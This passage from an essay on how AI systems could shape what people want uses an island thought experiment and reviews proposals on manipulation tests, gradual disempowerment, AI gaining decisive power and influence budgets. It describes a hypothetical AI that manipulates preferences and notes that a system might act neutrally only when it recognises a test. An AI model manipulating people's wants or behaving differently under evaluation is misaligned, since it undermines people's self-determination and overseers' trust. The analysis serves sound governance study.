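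The condition can also be met to different degrees, which we can measure by comparing the chance that the islanders get the city when the system favours it with the chance when the system favours the villages. If the compliant shaper's campaign works nine times in ten, and the islanders would otherwise keep their villages, the difference is 90 percentage points, while for the servant it is zero.

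The condition does not require anyone to classify messages, as a ban on particular tactics would. An adviser who warns of a flood passes if it would have given the same warning even if it had wanted people to stay. The system that picked a year of truthful briefings from thousands to win votes for the city fails, because it would have picked different ones if it had favoured the villages.

The condition must vary only which future the system favours, because varying the servant's readiness to do what people want would also change its results. The condition must also cover the makers' aims, because a company could build ten systems that favour no particular future, see which one happened to leave people wanting the city, and release only that one.

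Engineers could check this condition by instructing copies of a system to favour different futures, giving each copy the same simulated islanders, and comparing the results. This test might miss an aim that every copy retained from training. A system that recognised it might also behave more neutrally than it would on the island.

### Teachers who care what pupils learn

A good teacher wants her pupils to understand fractions, and they come to do so partly because she wants them to. If the aim condition covered every aim, her teaching would violate it.

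Byrnes raises this problem in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He considers an AI that gives people relevant information but has no opinion about what they end up wanting. He thinks this fits our intuitions about manipulation and "has a lot going for it". But he expects the most important use of advanced AI to be discovering important truths and explaining them to us, especially about how to handle still more powerful AI. He doubts that an AI of the kind he studies could explain something new and counterintuitive without caring whether the listener understood. He would prefer something like a disagreeable nerd, who notices where we are confused and keeps looking for a better way to set us right. Such an AI would steer our beliefs, which affect what we want.

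This is a good objection to an AI that doesn't care what people believe, but a weaker one to an AI that cares about their beliefs and not about what they then choose. A driving instructor can insist that a learner understand the brakes without caring where the learner drives. We could therefore limit the condition to aims about what people want or choose, and let the system aim for people to have accurate beliefs.

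Kanwal and Tran propose a rule about accuracy that shows why this is harder than it looks. They call it epistemic integrity. For each belief that feeds into people's preferences, the expected factual error must not rise from one step to the next:

expected error at t + 1 ≤ error at t.

Suppose the islanders hold ten mistaken beliefs, five that make the villages look better than they are and five that do the same for the city. A system that corrects only the first five obeys the rule because it makes no error larger, but every correction helps the city. The aim condition would rule out a system that chose those five because it favoured the city. A system that aimed only at accuracy would correct all ten if it had time. If it had time for only five, it couldn't identify the five that matter most by accuracy alone, because that depends partly on what the islanders care about.

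A system can also use an aim about the accuracy of people's beliefs to pursue an aim about what they want. For example, a system that aimed to get people to give up meat could adopt the aim that everyone understand how pigs live, and describe itself as neutral about what people eat. Letting people choose which topics they learn about would help, provided the system hadn't influenced that choice.

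The line also excludes some teaching that most of us value. Parents want children to become kind, not just to hold accurate beliefs about kindness. Kanwal and Tran note a tradition going back to Aristotle which holds that moral education should shape desire through habit. A society might reasonably leave this to people and forbid it to AI systems, but then an AI tutor could teach a child to read and not try to make the child love reading. If a parent asks for that, the aim is the parent's and not the system's, so the condition might allow it. But then the parent's aim would shape the child's wants, which we may or may not accept.

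### Power that nobody has used

Suppose a system could win any vote on the island within a week but never tries to. It would hold back whatever future it favoured, so it meets the aim condition, just as the servant does. The islanders form their own wants, but only because the system lets them.

Pettit's prisoner was in a similar position after he charmed the warder into unlocking the gate. The warder still had unchecked power over him, which republican philosophers such as Pettit call domination even if the warder never uses it. Applied to preferences, this idea requires more than the aim condition does: nobody should be able to reshape people's wants at will unless those people control how the ability is used.

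This matters because restraint can end without the islanders having any say. A new owner might buy the system, or an update might remove whatever made it hold back. The aim condition depends only on what this version of the system would do with other aims, while non-domination also depends on what someone could turn the system into.

Applied strictly, the requirement would rule out too much. A charismatic friend can change what we want, and few people would say that the friendship makes us less free. But we can usually stop listening to a friend, and other friends may disagree with her. The requirement is more plausible if it means that the more power an AI has to change what people want, the stronger the checks on it must be.

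One way to meet this requirement is to make the system bad at persuasion. Byrnes considers an AI that is like a first-rate but socially clueless engineer. He thinks keeping it that way would be very hard, because a competent enough system would work out how people respond. The alternative is to leave the ability in place and put its use under outside control. To learn how much control is needed, testers could order a copy of the system to persuade volunteers and measure how far the volunteers' views move. The result would only be a minimum estimate of the system's persuasive ability, because it may not try its hardest and better tactics may turn up later.

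### Drift that nobody intends

Suppose no system on the island favours either future. Dozens of AI systems make films, songs and stories, and stories set in cities happen to be cheaper to produce. Each year, 2% of those who still want the villages come to prefer the city. After seventeen years, the original 700 have fallen to about 496, and the villages have lost their majority. Every system passes the aim condition because none had an aim that could be varied, and whoever builds what the islanders want also passes the counterfactual test.

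*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how something like this could happen to a whole civilisation. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they have needed human work and thought to function. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. People can buy coffee because other people will pay for their work. If AI does the work instead, less money reaches workers by default, and what they want has less effect on what the economy produces.

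Culture has depended on people too. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as variants that compete to spread. Harmful variants have often spread, but those that badly damaged the communities that held them tended to die out with those communities. Once AI systems also create, select and pass on culture, a variant may succeed because it is easy for machines to reproduce. Their example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the character entered the training data for later models. Some models from other companies would then adopt the character after a few lines of prompting.

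AI could also speed up cultural change, leaving people less time to learn which new habits are bad for them. Kulveit and colleagues compare one possible result to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have new ways to make and share art but little influence over the states around them. Human culture might likewise flourish while people lose the ability to steer it as a whole.

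This argument is based on incentives, not on a measured trend. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that Sydney did little harm, and AI companies now usually modify their products to prevent such characters. Cheap films might not all push in one direction, either. But the mechanism could work even if no system were deceptive or had goals for society, so checking the aims of individual systems would not rule it out.

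The argument also shares a weakness with the counterfactual test. Kulveit and colleagues call a social system aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want. By that definition, a culture that taught everyone to want whatever the economy supplied would look better aligned than one that didn't. They recognise that culture shapes preferences, but reply that we can still study how cultural patterns affect human welfare. That is true, but it raises again the question of what makes a life go well.

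### Who can still decide, and what they can still want

People's preferences change in any society, so if drift is a loss of control, it has to take away something else, possibly their power to decide. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory to track that power in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research institute RAND. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, and minimal if losing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them.

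A committee of five that decides by majority illustrates what these measures detect. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten is entirely human. If they take three, none is, and the AI systems can decide without any human vote. The size and number of the coalitions stay the same, and only their membership changes.

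Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways in which AI can erode people's collective power. People may lose their places in decisions, AI systems may gain places, or AI systems may control the agenda by shaping which options reach the people who decide. At the end of this process, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A human dictator would also fit that description, so it matters who belongs to the coalition.

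These measures would miss the compliant shaper, because any 501 of the island's 1,000 adults, all of them human, can settle the vote both before and after its campaign. Agenda control comes closer to the problem, because people can hardly want an option they have never heard of. Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible" in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), and suggests watching how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. But a fall in overrides is hard to interpret, because the advice may have improved, people may have stopped checking it, or the AI may have taught them to want what it recommends.

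Chin and colleagues offer another candidate, the ability to set and reset goals. It can fail completely, as when a patient falls into a coma, or in one area, as when a parliament deadlocks over a single bill. It can also fail when people can't change a goal they already have. An organisation may buy an expensive AI system to pursue an objective, then find the system too costly or too deeply embedded to redirect. Goals can also shift without anyone deciding to change them. Chin and colleagues describe a research community that sets out to publish good work and ends up maximising the number of papers.

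Such drift is hard to notice because the new goal feels like one's own. Chin and colleagues recommend that people write down their goals before they start using AI heavily, then review them from time to time without its help. The notes would show that a person's goals had changed, but not what had changed them or whether the person had simply learned something.

Chin and colleagues say that no central authority has ever set humanity's goals, which emerge instead from culture, markets and competition between ideas. This makes a loss of control hard to define, because there was no central control to lose. But people did have a variety of communities that could notice when things were going badly and try something else. On the island, people would lose control through seventeen years of drift if nobody could organise village life any more, or if everyone heard about the villages only from the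 same films. If people still had real alternatives, understood them and could act on them, the same drift might be ordinary change.

### Independent influences and a way out

This suggests looking beyond the system under test to the society around it. One requirement is that people's wants have many independent sources, as Hayek's reply to Galbraith assumed. The AI market is not encouraging on this point, since Chin and colleagues cite a finding that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025.

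Counting suppliers isn't enough, because their influence may be correlated. If 100 assistants push people's views about equally hard, and any two of their pushes have a correlation of 0.5, their average varies as much as the average of about two independent assistants:

100 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 2.

Researchers could estimate such correlations by asking many systems the same contested questions, or by randomly switching volunteers between assistants and checking whether their views diverge. Measurements taken at one time could look reassuring but miss a slow trend that affects all the systems, such as competition to be the most engaging.

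*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) proposes AI agents that act for their users rather than for platforms. This would require public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, common technical standards, and rules to stop platforms from shutting out competitors. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that such agents could detect manipulation and warn people about it, if democracies support open access to the most advanced models. It also warns that AI companions can build up intimacy and then exploit it. An agent that filters everyone else's influence has a great deal of influence itself. Acting for the user doesn't remove this risk, since Alice's assistant also worked for her.

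A second requirement is that people can avoid an AI system's influence and still find work, follow the news and see a doctor. Researchers can check this by paying a random sample of people to leave and seeing what happens to them. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment of this kind from before the 2018 American elections. Losing access to Facebook reduced people's news consumption and political polarisation, and they reported greater well-being. But leaving one platform for a few weeks is much easier than leaving the systems that run an economy. Kulveit and colleagues expect staying out to put people at a growing disadvantage as more of culture passes through AI, until doing without it is like going to court without a lawyer.

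People who are free to leave may also stay because the system has made them want to. Leaving protects only the wants of the person who leaves. An islander who switches off the system in the first year will still have to live in the city if 501 others vote for it.

### Keeping a way back

Reversing course requires options and skills that people may stop maintaining once they rely on AI. Boudreaux gives three reasons a loss of agency could become permanent: AI systems that held power would have to decide to give it back, people might no longer know how to do the work, and removing the systems would be costly and complex. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making.

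The most direct check is to work without the AI for a while. Chin and colleagues report a trial in which people who had practised fractions with an AI assistant, then unexpectedly lost it, solved 57% of test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had it. Something similar could happen to a planning office, and working without the system for one month each year would reveal it. But a planned drill may be too easy, since the office can prepare for it and the system will be back in a month.

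Chin and colleagues also suggest giving AI systems more responsibility in small, reversible steps, and reducing it when they do worse than what they replaced. Their example is the payments company Klarna, which said its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents and handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Service on unusual cases then got much worse, and the company committed to hiring people again.

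Klarna could tell that it had gone too far because its customers still wanted good service. Reversing a change in wants is different, because people who now prefer the new arrangement have no reason to go back. Persuading them to want the old one again might itself be manipulation. But a society can preserve the option of going back. The islanders could keep some villages inhabited for the first twenty years and require another vote before abandoning them. This would be expensive, and the compliant shaper could campaign before the second vote too.

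### Public limits on influence

A market left to itself may not provide any of these protections, so people may want public authority over how AI influences what they want. Kanwal and Tran argue that responsible AI design means governing this influence, not trying to eliminate it. They propose a budget. Let Δ(t) be the distance between the preferences people can be expected to have at time t with the system and those they could be expected to have under a baseline policy. A system may operate only if

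Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t.

For an AI tutor, the baseline might be a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran also want stricter requirements for systems with more influence, so a system that has only slight, brief influence might not need such modelling.

On the island, distance could be the percentage-point change in the share of adults who want the city. A cap of 5 points would stop the compliant shaper, which needs about 20 to win a majority, but it would not protect a narrow majority. Under a total budget, a lasting change of 1 point uses up 1 point every month, or 600 over the fifty-year plan, even if the change comes from people who gave up an addiction and are glad they did. Because Δ compares expected preferences, it might show no influence from a system that is equally likely to push a person towards either extreme.

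Kanwal and Tran do not specify the distance measure, the baseline or the size of the limits. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is not enough where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Setting the measure, baseline and limits is partly a political choice, but they name no public body to make it. A regulator could require companies to keep a random group of users on the baseline and publish how far other users' preferences diverge from that group's, though this would miss influence that spreads between the groups.

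Publishing the figures would not be enough to give people control. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* says of automated decisions in general: "a decision explained is still a decision imposed". Islanders who think a system has exceeded its limits would need to be able to complain to someone with the power to stop it. One could check whether complaints work by counting how many lead to a change, although a persuasive system would leave few people wanting to complain.

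Governments also have power over what people come to want. Chin and colleagues point out that governments may use AI to strengthen their own control at the people's expense, and the Carnegie Endowment warns that a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy would let leaders escape human checks. One safeguard is to apply the aim condition to regulators too, by asking whether they would have set the same limits if they had preferred the other future. Limits on the methods and amount of influence are more likely to pass this test than a list of approved wants. But officials who favour the city could still choose a cap just loose enough for the city's campaign to succeed, and defend it as a neutral rule.
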